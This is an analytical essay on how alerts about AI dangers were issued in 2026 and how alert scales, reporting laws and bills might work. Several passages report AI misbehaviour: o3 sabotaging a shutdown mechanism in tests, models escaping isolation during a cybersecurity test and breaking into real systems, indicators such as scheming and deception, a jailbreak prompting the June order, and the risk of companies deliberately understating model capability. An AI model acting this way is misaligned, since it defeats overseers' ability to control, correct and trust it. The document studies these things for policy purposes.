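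Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind that. METR disclosed in a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers. METR learned more than it had in October, but it could share less of what it learned with the public. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which helps, but readers still have to trust its judgment on the rest.

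Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. The essay responds to a pledge by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to give evaluators such as METR ongoing access much like an employee's. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. An accountant with strong social ties to a client's employees would probably have to decline the audit, and METR acknowledges that some of its staff have such ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research center with some of them.

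Gyges is right that METR lacks the authority of a bank supervisor, which a bank can't dismiss. The charge that METR is too close to Anthropic looks weaker given what METR has published. Besides the two reviews of the August report, METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. A captured reviewer probably wouldn't have published three such criticisms in six months, though outsiders can't tell whether a tougher reviewer would have been more critical.

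Having to show evidence to an outsider can help even before the outsider reads it. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and reported three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while assembling material for METR, the company came across a set of transcripts its first search had missed and found a fourth case in it. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

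### When one company acts alone

Even an honest developer with perfect tests may achieve little by acting alone on its alert. Anthropic gave this reason in February 2026 when it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry and dropped its pledge to pause alone.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Three companies have equally capable models, and an attacker needs only one of them. There is a 50% chance that such models would enable an attack that does 3,000 units of harm, so the average harm is 1,500 units. A developer that holds back its model loses 300 units.

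| Companies that hold back | Total cost to them | Average harm avoided |
|---|---|---|
| One | 300 | 0 |
| Two | 600 | 0 |
| All three | 900 | 1,500 |

Holding back is clearly worthwhile if all three companies do it. A company that does it alone spends 300 and prevents no loss, because the attacker uses a competitor's model. Under the cost-loss rule, no probability of danger would justify holding back alone.

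An informal agreement wouldn't entirely solve this. Suppose two of the companies have held back. The third can prevent 1,500 of harm by joining them, but most of that harm would fall on other people. If the company would bear a tenth of it, or 150, it still does better by releasing the model and avoiding the 300 cost of holding back. It would keep to the agreement only if it faced a penalty of more than 150 or cared enough about everyone else's losses.

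This is a collective action problem, in which each company does what makes sense for itself and the result is worse for everyone. It explains why Anthropic would commit to steps that are useful whatever its rivals do, such as publishing risk reports and giving outside evaluators access, but merely recommend steps that work only if every company takes them.

However, the example understates the benefit of acting alone, because competitors are rarely level. If the nearest one is three months behind, a company that holds back gives defenders three months, which is long enough to fix many software flaws. A company that pauses also pressures the others to explain why they haven't, and withdrawing its pledge relieves that pressure. The problem of acting alone is mildest for a watch, since extra tests and plans cost little and are useful whatever competitors do. It is worst for the most expensive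 responses, where Anthropic gave up its commitment.

A government could solve the problem by giving every developer the same order, but in June 2026 the US government gave an order to only one developer.

### June: an order without a stated trigger

Anthropic had launched two models that week. According to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), it offered Fable 5 to everyone but kept Mythos 5 for its partners in Glasswing, a program for selected organizations. A restricted release shows the public that the developer considers a model risky, but it is a weak alert because only the developer has to act.

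At 5:21 pm on June 12, Anthropic received a government letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic complied by switching off both models for every customer.

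The letter cited national security but did not explain the concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company understood the trigger to be a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, already known flaws, and it reported that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to every frontier developer would essentially stop all new releases.

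That is one side's account, and the government may have had evidence it could not share. But whatever the evidence was, keeping the trigger secret meant that other developers didn't know what would bring them a similar order, and Anthropic couldn't tell from the letter what it would have to fix. Access returned on June 30, after 18 days.

The order was also poorly suited to the supposed danger, because a jailbreak works for a user of any nationality and an order aimed at foreigners would not have stopped Americans from using it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's client guide, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. Officials seem to have used export controls because they had no law written for this purpose.

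Anthropic did not object in principle to being stopped. It wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

On June 22, ten days after the order, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued an alert. Unlike the order, it was public, addressed to leaders and businesses everywhere, and not binding. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* quotes its forecast: "The timeline is not years, it is months". The alert called on boards and executives to make sure their defenses would hold up in a real incident and to use AI to strengthen them.

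The Five Eyes named no AI company in their alert. Despite its urgent tone, the alert was closest to an outlook, because it described a general danger over months and left readers to decide how to prepare. A board can easily agree that its defenses should work under pressure without changing them.

### December: four alerts in five days

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) did better on December 1. It acted because two AI models had solved the hardest hacking exercise that AISI had built, a test in which nobody had planted a flaw for them to find. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, NCSC told organizations that this changed their risk. Its advice, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, was to expose fewer systems to the internet and install security fixes within hours.

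Of the 2026 episodes, this one was the closest to a weather alert. One public body ran the test, another issued the notice, and neither sells AI models. An IT manager could check by the end of the week whether their company had done what NCSC asked.

The alerts about cryptography were much harder to follow. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and another on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing them put nobody at immediate risk. On November 30, Anthropic published a theoretical attack related to the new post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Independent cryptographers judged it not to be a practical threat.

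Two days later, the NSA, the US agency that breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own, told the operators and suppliers of the most sensitive government networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It explained in general terms that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that weakened some cryptography already in use, adding to existing concern about quantum computers.

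NSA told operators to list everything that relied on vulnerable cryptography, require the new standards in purchases, and plan to replace equipment that could not be updated. It told them to prioritize the signatures that devices use to check their own built-in software, because these may be impossible to change after purchase. A device bought this year with the wrong signature could stay vulnerable for as long as it is in use, which is a good reason to act long before an attack is likely. NSA added that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, so even a prompt switch will be too late to protect some secrets.

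On the same day, NSA and two other US offices said in a joint statement that the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography. They reached this assessment in consultation with the AI companies, so the government's alert depended partly on the companies' judgment. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported both messages together. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, endorsed the call to speed up. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician who has worked on cryptography, called such a warning from NSA "quite rare" (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

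"Immediately accelerate" and "no immediate threat" are compatible if the work takes years. Rob Joyce, formerly of NSA, made the same point by calling the matter a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency, which is roughly the difference between a watch and a warning. Without agreed terms for this distinction, many people thought the two statements were contradictory. They also confused the secret discoveries with the paper Anthropic had published that Monday. Geller reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to move quickly (*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, 2026).

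NCSC tried to clear this up on December 3. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists the discovery was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's paper. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that NCSC had learned of it from the United States through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms, but said people should not worry about their bank accounts and users of reputable services would get the new protection automatically. NCSC kept its existing deadline of 2030 for the most important systems and insisted it was not optional.

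Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI did not issue their own statement until December 5. Their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the US government. The companies asked everyone to follow NSA's steps and moved their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. The new date is probably the most informative part of the statement, because it shows how seriously people who know the details take the weaknesses. But other organizations now have to choose between a 2027 and a 2030 deadline without the evidence that led the experts to either.

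| Alert in 2026 | Issuer | Trigger | Who must do what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted release of Mythos 5, June | Anthropic | Its own judgment | Anthropic limits access to partners |
| Order of June 12 | US Commerce Department | Not stated | Anthropic suspends access for foreign nationals |
| Cyber warning of June 22 | Five Eyes | Progress in frontier AI, with no company named | Boards make sure their defenses work |
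| Cyber alert of December 1 | NCSC | Two models solved AISI's hardest exercise | Organizations reduce exposure and install fixes within hours |
| Cryptography alert of December 2 | NSA | Companies' private disclosures | Operators of sensitive government networks replace vulnerable cryptography |
| Cryptography statement of December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Weaknesses found while testing unreleased models | Everyone follows NSA's steps |

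### Warnings that change the danger

Rival companies and attackers can read an alert about AI and change their plans, whereas a tornado warning does not affect the tornado's path.

News that a flaw exists helps people looking for it, even if no method is published. Researchers might hesitate to spend a year looking for a flaw that may not exist, but not after two companies have each announced finding one. The advice to operators can reveal more. NSA did not name the broken algorithms, but it told operators which ones to remove. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from that guidance that the discovery might be an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer.

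Suppose an attacker has ten algorithms to investigate, only one of which is weak, and needs a month for each. Finding the weak one takes 5.5 months on average. If the official advice narrows the list to two, the average falls to 1.5 months. Vaguer advice would reveal less to the attacker, but operators need to know which two to replace.

Anthropic had the same worry about competitors when it redacted METR's evidence on automated research. A detailed account of how AI speeds up research could help other companies speed up theirs, and bring the danger sooner. But the argument is also convenient for Anthropic, because the details that would help a competitor are often those that would let an outsider check Anthropic's rating.

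An alert can also remove the danger it describes. If every important system switches to new cryptography in time, no attack will follow, and the alert will look like a false alarm. Tornado warnings don't have this problem, because taking shelter doesn't stop the tornado, and the Weather Service can still count it when checking whether its warnings were right. Checking AI alerts the same way would be misleading, since some of the apparent false alarms would be the alerts that worked best.

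Public alarm also does harm. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) noted in *The world is not ending*, an Axios report on the December announcements, that bitcoin had plunged and cybersecurity stocks had soared as investors tried to interpret the warnings. Officials had to assure people that they did not need to hoard food.

### The case for a confidential tier

A confidential tier would let a developer alert the people who can reduce the danger before alerting everyone else. Security researchers already do this with ordinary software flaws. They usually tell the manufacturer first and give it a set period, often 90 days, to release a fix before they publish the flaw.

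The companies and agencies improvised something similar in December. The developers told the US government, which told Britain through classified channels. Network operators then got a list of actions, and the public got a general notice. At each step more people learned about the danger, but in less detail. This is sensible if defenders need time and the details would help an attacker, as they would here. That reasoning would not have justified keeping the July findings secret, because no system in use depended on the weakened methods.

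Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets the civilian standards, published one short statement that named no algorithms. NIST did not link to it from its own home page. The experts who knew more had reportedly agreed to keep quiet, and other people had to rely on hints. Soghoian worries that organizations will now break important systems by rushing a replacement that needs careful testing.

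Soghoian also says the government has a conflict of interest, because NSA's codebreakers benefit from the same kind of weakness that its defenders are supposed to fix. Outsiders can't tell whether NSA already knew about these weaknesses. The US government has a process for deciding when to reveal the flaws it finds, but Soghoian thinks it favors secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. Having a government issue alerts instead of a company therefore replaces one conflict of interest with another. An agency such as NCSC or NIST might be a better issuer than NSA, but only if other agencies share enough information with it.

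Above all, a confidential tier needs a deadline for disclosure. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding the dates of their discoveries as well as the methods, so outsiders can't work out how much lead time the public lost. The companies could give the dates to an independent body now and publish them once the important systems are safe. Without some rule like that, even the people running a confidential watch would find it very hard to distinguish from a cover-up.

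### What the law requires

Reporting laws for frontier AI mostly require reports after an incident has happened, so they are more like a rule for reporting tornado damage than one for issuing a tornado watch.

| Law | What the developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
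| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |
| European Union, AI Act | Serious incidents | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |

California's law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report critical incidents. These include harm from a catastrophic risk, and injuries or deaths that result from the theft of a model's weights or from losing control of a model. The only kind that requires no injury is when a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

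The New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will apply to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and impose fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

In the European Union, developers who sign the voluntary code of practice agree to reporting deadlines that depend on how severe the harm is. They have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Similarly, a severity tag on a severe thunderstorm warning determines whether phones sound an alarm.

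None of these incident rules would clearly have covered the cryptographic weaknesses, because researchers had found a dangerous ability that nobody had used to hurt anyone. The two companies reported it anyway, but a less careful developer might not have.

Two other duties come closer to a watch. California requires large developers to send the state summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. A new ability could appear in one of these summaries, though possibly months after it was discovered. The EU requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model passes a set amount of training compute, or after the developer knows that it will. This trigger comes early, and anyone with the records can check it, but it measures the size of a training run rather than what the model can do.

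The European Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The United States has no equivalent law for AI, so the June order had to rely on export controls.

### Bills that would let the government block a model

Three proposals in Congress would change that, though none had become law by early December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

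| Proposal | Sponsor or status | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside companies and makes developers liable for some harms |

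The choice between letting the government block models and requiring developers to get approval matters most when test results are ambiguous, as they now often are. An unclear result allows release if the government must show that a model is dangerous before blocking it, but can prevent release if the developer needs approval first. An approval rule could therefore delay many harmless models, depending on how much doubt the regulator would accept.

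The SAFE AI proposal deals most directly with the conflicts of interest. Evaluators with legal authority would not need a developer's permission, which answers Gyges's main objection to METR. Liability would make a developer bear more of the harm to others when its model does something unintended. In the three-company example, the last company released its model because it would bear only a tenth of the harm. If it had to pay for all 1,500, it would hold back. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow, so no company would have to slow down alone.

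Developers are also trying to influence these rules, and even a company that sincerely wants a regulator may prefer a lenient one. A draft bill by Anthropic leaked in the fall. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, called it a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. Mowshowitz was not sure it was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

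Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start until 18 months after it passed. Anthropic took about that long to get from Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it could not rule out the lower biology threshold, to Claude Mythos 5.2.

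## Public alert scales proposed for AI

The companies and agencies that issued alerts about AI in 2026 had no common scale, so readers had to judge how the alerts compared. Several groups have since proposed scales. The United States tried a public scale for terrorism, another danger with few past cases and mostly secret evidence, and dropped it after nine years.

### Nine years at yellow or above

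In March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks, the Bush administration introduced the Homeland Security Advisory System. It had five colors: green for a low risk of attack, blue for guarded, yellow for elevated, orange for high and red for severe. Officials had to consider whether a threat was credible, corroborated, specific and imminent, and how grave the consequences could be. The presidential directive set no cutoffs for these factors, so two officials could read the same intelligence and choose different colors.

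The public could not check the choice of alert level because most of the intelligence was secret. In 2005, after leaving office, Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security, said that other officials had sometimes pushed to raise the level on evidence he thought was too weak.

The US Conference of Mayors estimated in March 2003, as the Iraq War began, that cities were spending about $70 million a week on extra security under the orange alert. Households had much less idea what to do. The usual advice was to be vigilant and have an emergency plan, which applied equally at yellow. During an orange alert in February 2003, officials suggested keeping duct tape and plastic sheeting at home in case of a chemical attack. Shoppers emptied the shelves, and within days Ridge had to ask people not to start sealing their windows.

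The level never fell below yellow. Officials used red once, for a few days in August 2006, for flights from Britain after police there uncovered a plot to blow up airliners. They put the rest of air travel at orange that week and left it there until the system ended in April 2011. They had an understandable reason not to lower it, since an official who lowers the level will be blamed if an attack follows and won't be thanked if nothing happens. But travelers who hear the same orange announcement for almost five years stop learning anything from it.

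The replacement, the National Terrorism Advisory System, has no permanent alert level. The Department of Homeland Security can issue an "elevated" alert for a credible threat or an "imminent" alert for one that is also specific and about to happen, which is close to the difference between a watch and a warning. An alert should describe the threat, name the places or groups at risk where possible, and tell people what to do. It expires on a set date unless the secretary extends it.

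The department issued no alert of either kind in the system's first decade. In December 2015 it added a lower tier, the "bulletin", for general trends. Bulletins also expire, but from January 2021 to November 2023 the department kept issuing new ones to replace them, with only one short gap. Officials have to defend an alert again in public when it expires, but they can keep renewing it.

AI policy already has some of the same secrecy. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it. Other people need to be able to read a framework if it will be used to judge developers' models.

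### Grading what happened or what could happen

Some proposed AI scales grade incidents, and others grade capabilities. An incident scale is easier to check because investigators can look at what happened. But it is a poor basis for a watch if the first incident could be a catastrophe. A tornado's Enhanced Fujita rating, for example, is based on the damage the tornado caused, so it comes too late to warn people.

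The most detailed public scale so far mixes the two. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposed it for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The paper defines loss of control as an AI system departing so far from its authorized limits that its operators can no longer prevent, contain or undo the results.

They borrowed a method from intelligence agencies called indications and warning. Analysts list in advance the behaviors that would suggest a threat, called indicators, and then record each case in which they actually see one, called an indication. The list for AI has seven indicators:

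- scheming, or secretly pursuing other goals while appearing to cooperate
- manipulating vulnerable users or operators
- deceiving people
- resisting shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources without permission
- competently pursuing the wrong goal
- drifting away from safe behavior over time

In one example of a wrong goal, a system was trained to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a simple video game level. When researchers moved the coin to the middle, the system ran past it to the end, because it had learned to go right rather than to collect coins. In an example of resisting shutdown, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials run by Palisade Research.

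| Level | Main triggers |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications, even in research |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that find the same indicator |
| 3, high | Similar incidents across different uses, or two indicators in the same system |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
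| 5, emergency | Controls have failed, corrections do not work, and harm is occurring at scale |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues decline to say which level applies today, but they report that all seven indicators have already appeared across experiments, academic research and real use. This seems to meet the triggers for at least Level 2.

Events later in 2026 are much harder to classify. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models that broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test also got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. This could be Level 1, because it began in a controlled test, or Level 4, because the models undermined safety controls and harmed another company. The scale's wording doesn't make clear whether Level 4 requires all of its listed triggers or just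 one. Grading incidents by where their effects occurred, regardless of what the developer was trying to do, would help.

The scale also provides no way to lower the alert level. If the level depends on how many studies have found an indicator, it can never fall, because past findings stay in the count. Counting only incidents and findings from a recent period, such as the past year, would fix this.

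The scale's larger weakness is that no level requires anyone to act. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues plan to publish risk-reduction measures later, and the institute intends to keep monitoring the indicators itself. They also warn that systems may already be in use at scale by Level 4, and that AI may act too fast for people to respond. If so, the important actions belong at Levels 2 and 3, where developers most need instructions.

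The institute cites Britain's terrorism threat levels as one of the models for its loss-of-control scale. Those five levels are based on how likely an attack is, from highly unlikely to highly likely in the near future. The loss-of-control scale is based on evidence and harm instead, so a reader who learns that the level is 3 still doesn't know how likely Level 5 is.

### Escalate, alert or discard

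*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure for sorting incidents after they happen. An official works through eight criteria in order and reaches one of three results. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate a response, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is needed.

The official first asks whether AI helped cause the incident and whether it falls within the procedure's scope. Three kinds of incident then go straight to "escalate" even if nobody has been harmed: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a leak of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control over a model. This rule is based on the short list of diseases that countries must always report to WHO.

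For everything else, the official checks whether the incident shares a cause with earlier ones and, if it does, judges them together. The remaining criteria are the kind and severity of harm, whether it crosses borders, whether it is irreversible, and whether a near miss has exposed a weakness that other systems share. An incident is generally escalated only if the harm is severe and has a cross-border element, while a near miss that exposes a shared weakness leads to an alert.

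Gomez and colleagues tried the procedure on ten documented incidents.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | State-sponsored cyber-espionage, mass deepfakes, psychological harm from chatbots, a Russian-funded influence campaign, poisoned training data |
| Alert (2) | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents, an agent that acted against its instructions' intent |
| Discard (3) | An alleged ricin plot, military targeting, a failure to pass on a credible sign of danger |

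The procedure worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear cause. Judging incidents together mattered most for the deepfakes, because an official looking at any one image would see moderate harm to one person. At the peak, xAI's Grok was producing about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour.

The severity scale did not fit these cases well, though. Neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached "severe" in any single category of harm, because the categories had no good descriptions of distress or loss of dignity. The team still escalated both for their combined severity. That may well be right, but it suggests that the team relied more on its own judgment than on the criteria.

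The test also can't give a false alarm ratio, because it used ten incidents, all chosen to cover different risks. An official applying the procedure to thousands of ordinary reports might escalate far too many.

Gomez and colleagues are most useful on continuous harms. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. An alert triggered by the existence of such harm would always be on, but without that trigger, nobody would be alerted to a harm that may affect half a million people.

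One proposal is to copy banks, which expect some fraud and respond when losses exceed a set tolerance. An abnormal change in the rate, severity or spread of the harm would trigger an alert. With a hypothetical tolerance of 0.10%, for example, an alert would begin when the share of users affected rose above that figure and end when it fell back. Epidemiologists similarly compare flu cases with a seasonal baseline. The danger is that people come to accept the baseline. A steady rate of 0.07% would never trigger an alert, so someone still has to decide whether that rate is tolerable.

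They also want triggers that officials can measure. EU rules for financial firms use thresholds such as 100,000 affected clients, an outage of more than 24 hours, or effects in at least two member states. These are much easier to check than whether an AI company has infringed a fundamental right, and they cover incidents well below the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage in California's law.

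### China's colors

China already has a national system of graded alerts for cybersecurity. Its 2017 emergency plan sorts incidents into four grades of severity and matches each grade to a color of early warning, from blue to red. Provinces and ministries can issue alerts up to orange for their own area or industry, while a national office issues red ones. Whoever issues an alert also decides when to lift it.

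A red alert means an incident of the highest grade has happened or may happen. A network operator can therefore tell from the color how bad the incident could be, but not whether to prepare for it or respond to it. The Weather Service separates the two by issuing a "watch" when people should prepare for a storm and a "warning" when they should respond to it.

In 2025 the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, which writes China's cybersecurity standards, applied the approach to generative AI services. Its emergency guide grades incidents by severity and divides the response into four phases: preparation, monitoring and early warning, incident handling, and review. The phases are a sensible checklist for a company and include early warning, but they describe only the order of the work. An operator still needs a trigger for moving from monitoring to handling.

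The committee grades risks separately from incidents. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), written under the guidance of the country's internet regulator, has an appendix of principles for grading AI safety risks. The preface lists automated cyberattacks as a new danger and raises the question of whether AI that improves itself could develop faster than people can foresee or control. An incident scale would be of little use against runaway self-improvement, so it helps that the committee also has risk-grading principles to build on.

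### A hazard scale for American models

On November 17, 2026, Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat from Arizona, proposed a federal scale for AI models, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have the standards agency NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defense, intelligence and health agencies together define hazard levels and the safeguards for each. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners based inside the companies would check that each model's safeguards matched its risk.

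Kelly's two models are the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Both classify a facility by what it contains. The department sorts nuclear facilities largely by how much radioactive material they hold, and a laboratory that handles the Ebola virus normally needs the highest biosafety level, 4. Its staff wear protective suits whether or not there has been a leak.

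This would be a capability scale, not an alert. It would give every developer the same rules, a large improvement on each company writing its own, and it suits a danger that lasts as long as the model does. But a hazard level covers only the safeguards a model needs now. To warn that the next model may need more, the agencies would have to add something like Google's alert thresholds.

The framework doesn't specify the number of levels or the criteria for assigning a model to one. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, but for AI the agencies would face the same ambiguous tests that Anthropic and OpenAI have struggled with. Six months is also less time than the laboratory trial with beginners took.

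### OpenAI's moving limit

On November 30, OpenAI proposed ways of pacing AI development, as it had promised. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested measuring progress by perplexity.

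Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. At each point in a passage, the model gives a probability to each possible next word (strictly, the next token). Its perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next. Suppose a passage has three words, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. This is roughly equivalent to choosing among four equally likely words each time.

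This measure is attractive as a trigger because developers can calculate it cheaply while a model is still training, and it changes smoothly, so they could see a limit coming. Most tests for dangerous abilities have none of these advantages.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. Such training can make a model much better at hacking or mathematics without making it any better at predicting ordinary text, so a developer that had reached the limit could keep improving its model without crossing it.

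Gaming is a worse problem under a limit than with ordinary benchmarks. Companies usually want a high score, which takes some effort to fake. Under a limit, they would want their models to look weaker than they are, and it is easy to get a low score on purpose.

Perplexity is also an odd way to compare AI with people. Researchers at Redwood Research found in 2022 that even fairly small language models, which were not dangerous, predicted the next token better than humans did. Other tests would have to show which real abilities a given perplexity corresponds to, and each new training method could make those results invalid.

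Kaplan's objections are strong enough to rule out perplexity as the only measure for a binding limit, but they matter less for a watch. If a drop in perplexity only prompted developers to run their slower tests early, a misleading figure would result in some extra testing, and a company would gain little by faking one.

### How many tiers?

The proposals differ widely in how many steps they use and what they expect of people at each.

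| Scale | Grades | Steps | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Evidence of loss of control, and harm | 6, including a baseline | The institute monitors; no official issuer | Not yet specified |
| Gomez and colleagues | Incidents | 3 | Officials applying the criteria | Coordinate, share information or do nothing |
| China's 2017 cybersecurity plan | Incidents, actual or possible | 4 | National office for red; provinces and ministries below | A graded emergency response |
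| Senator Kelly's framework | Models | Not specified | Federal agencies | Safeguards for each level |
| OpenAI's limits | Models | A series, not yet set | Companies, by agreement | Show safeguards before going further |

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts in the fall of 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements. The experts broadly agreed that there should be several types of threshold, each with its own purpose, such as triggering closer study, requiring more safeguards or pausing development. They were uncertain how many tiers each type should have, and several said it depended on the circumstances.

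Respondents also generally agreed that a company should tell the public and key stakeholders when its model crosses a threshold, but they did not agree on what else the company should do. The survey is two years old and did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea, so it may overstate support for them. Still, most of these scales can fairly be described the same way, with agreement on giving notice but not on what else to do.

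The better way to choose the number of tiers is to start from the actions they should prompt. If an easy precaution and a burdensome one are worth taking at different probabilities, each needs its own tier, and a tier that changes nobody's behavior can be dropped. By that test, the color-coded terrorism scale had at least two levels too many. Three tiers seem enough for most AI dangers: ordinary monitoring, a watch and a warning.

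### A worked example for biological weapons

The following scheme is an illustration with invented thresholds, and no developer or government has adopted it. It concerns the higher of Anthropic's two biology thresholds, which covers help with inventing a new weapon. It uses the kind of exercise Anthropic already runs, in which teams of biologists plan a response to an engineered disease with a model's help.

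| | Monitoring | Watch | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any new frontier model | Graders estimate that the model saved the teams at least 10 working days | Graders rate a plan at least 6 out of 10 for feasibility, and a laboratory test of a different kind agrees |
| Issuer | The developer | The developer, within a week of the result | A government testing institute |
| Action | Run the exercise and publish the scores | Begin the laboratory test, prepare stronger safeguards, and privately brief health officials and companies that sell DNA | Limit the model to approved users, secure its weights, and apply the same rules to every model that is equally capable |
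| Review date | Every three months | Six months, with no extension | Every three months, in public |

Under these triggers, Claude Mythos 5.2 would have set off a watch in November 2026 but not a warning, because no plan in Anthropic's exercises had scored above 3 for feasibility. Anthropic would then have until May 2027 to resolve the watch.

The laboratory test would have to be small to fit into six months. It might cover only the hardest step and use a harmless organism. A second round of grading would be quicker but would add little, because graders who overrate one well-written plan will probably overrate the next.

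The developer issues the watch because it sees the results first and the actions at that stage are easy to carry out, but a public body issues the warning, which has to bind rival companies too. The public body should also choose the graders, because the developer has a stake in the scores.

A sudden jump in ability could still move a model from monitoring straight to a warning, skipping the watch. This is acceptable, just as forecasters can issue a tornado warning without first issuing a watch.

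If the developer misses the six-month deadline, the institute would take over the decision. A warning's restrictions would stay in force until the institute decided otherwise, so that a missed review could not remove safeguards from a dangerous model. Every three months, the institute would have to publish its reasons for keeping the restrictions.

### How an AI alert could end

A tornado watch ends when the weather moves on, but a model that can help design a weapon will still be able to do so next year. A developer that runs such a model on its own computers can withdraw it, as Anthropic did for 18 days in June. Once someone has published the weights of an equally capable model, nobody can recall the copies.

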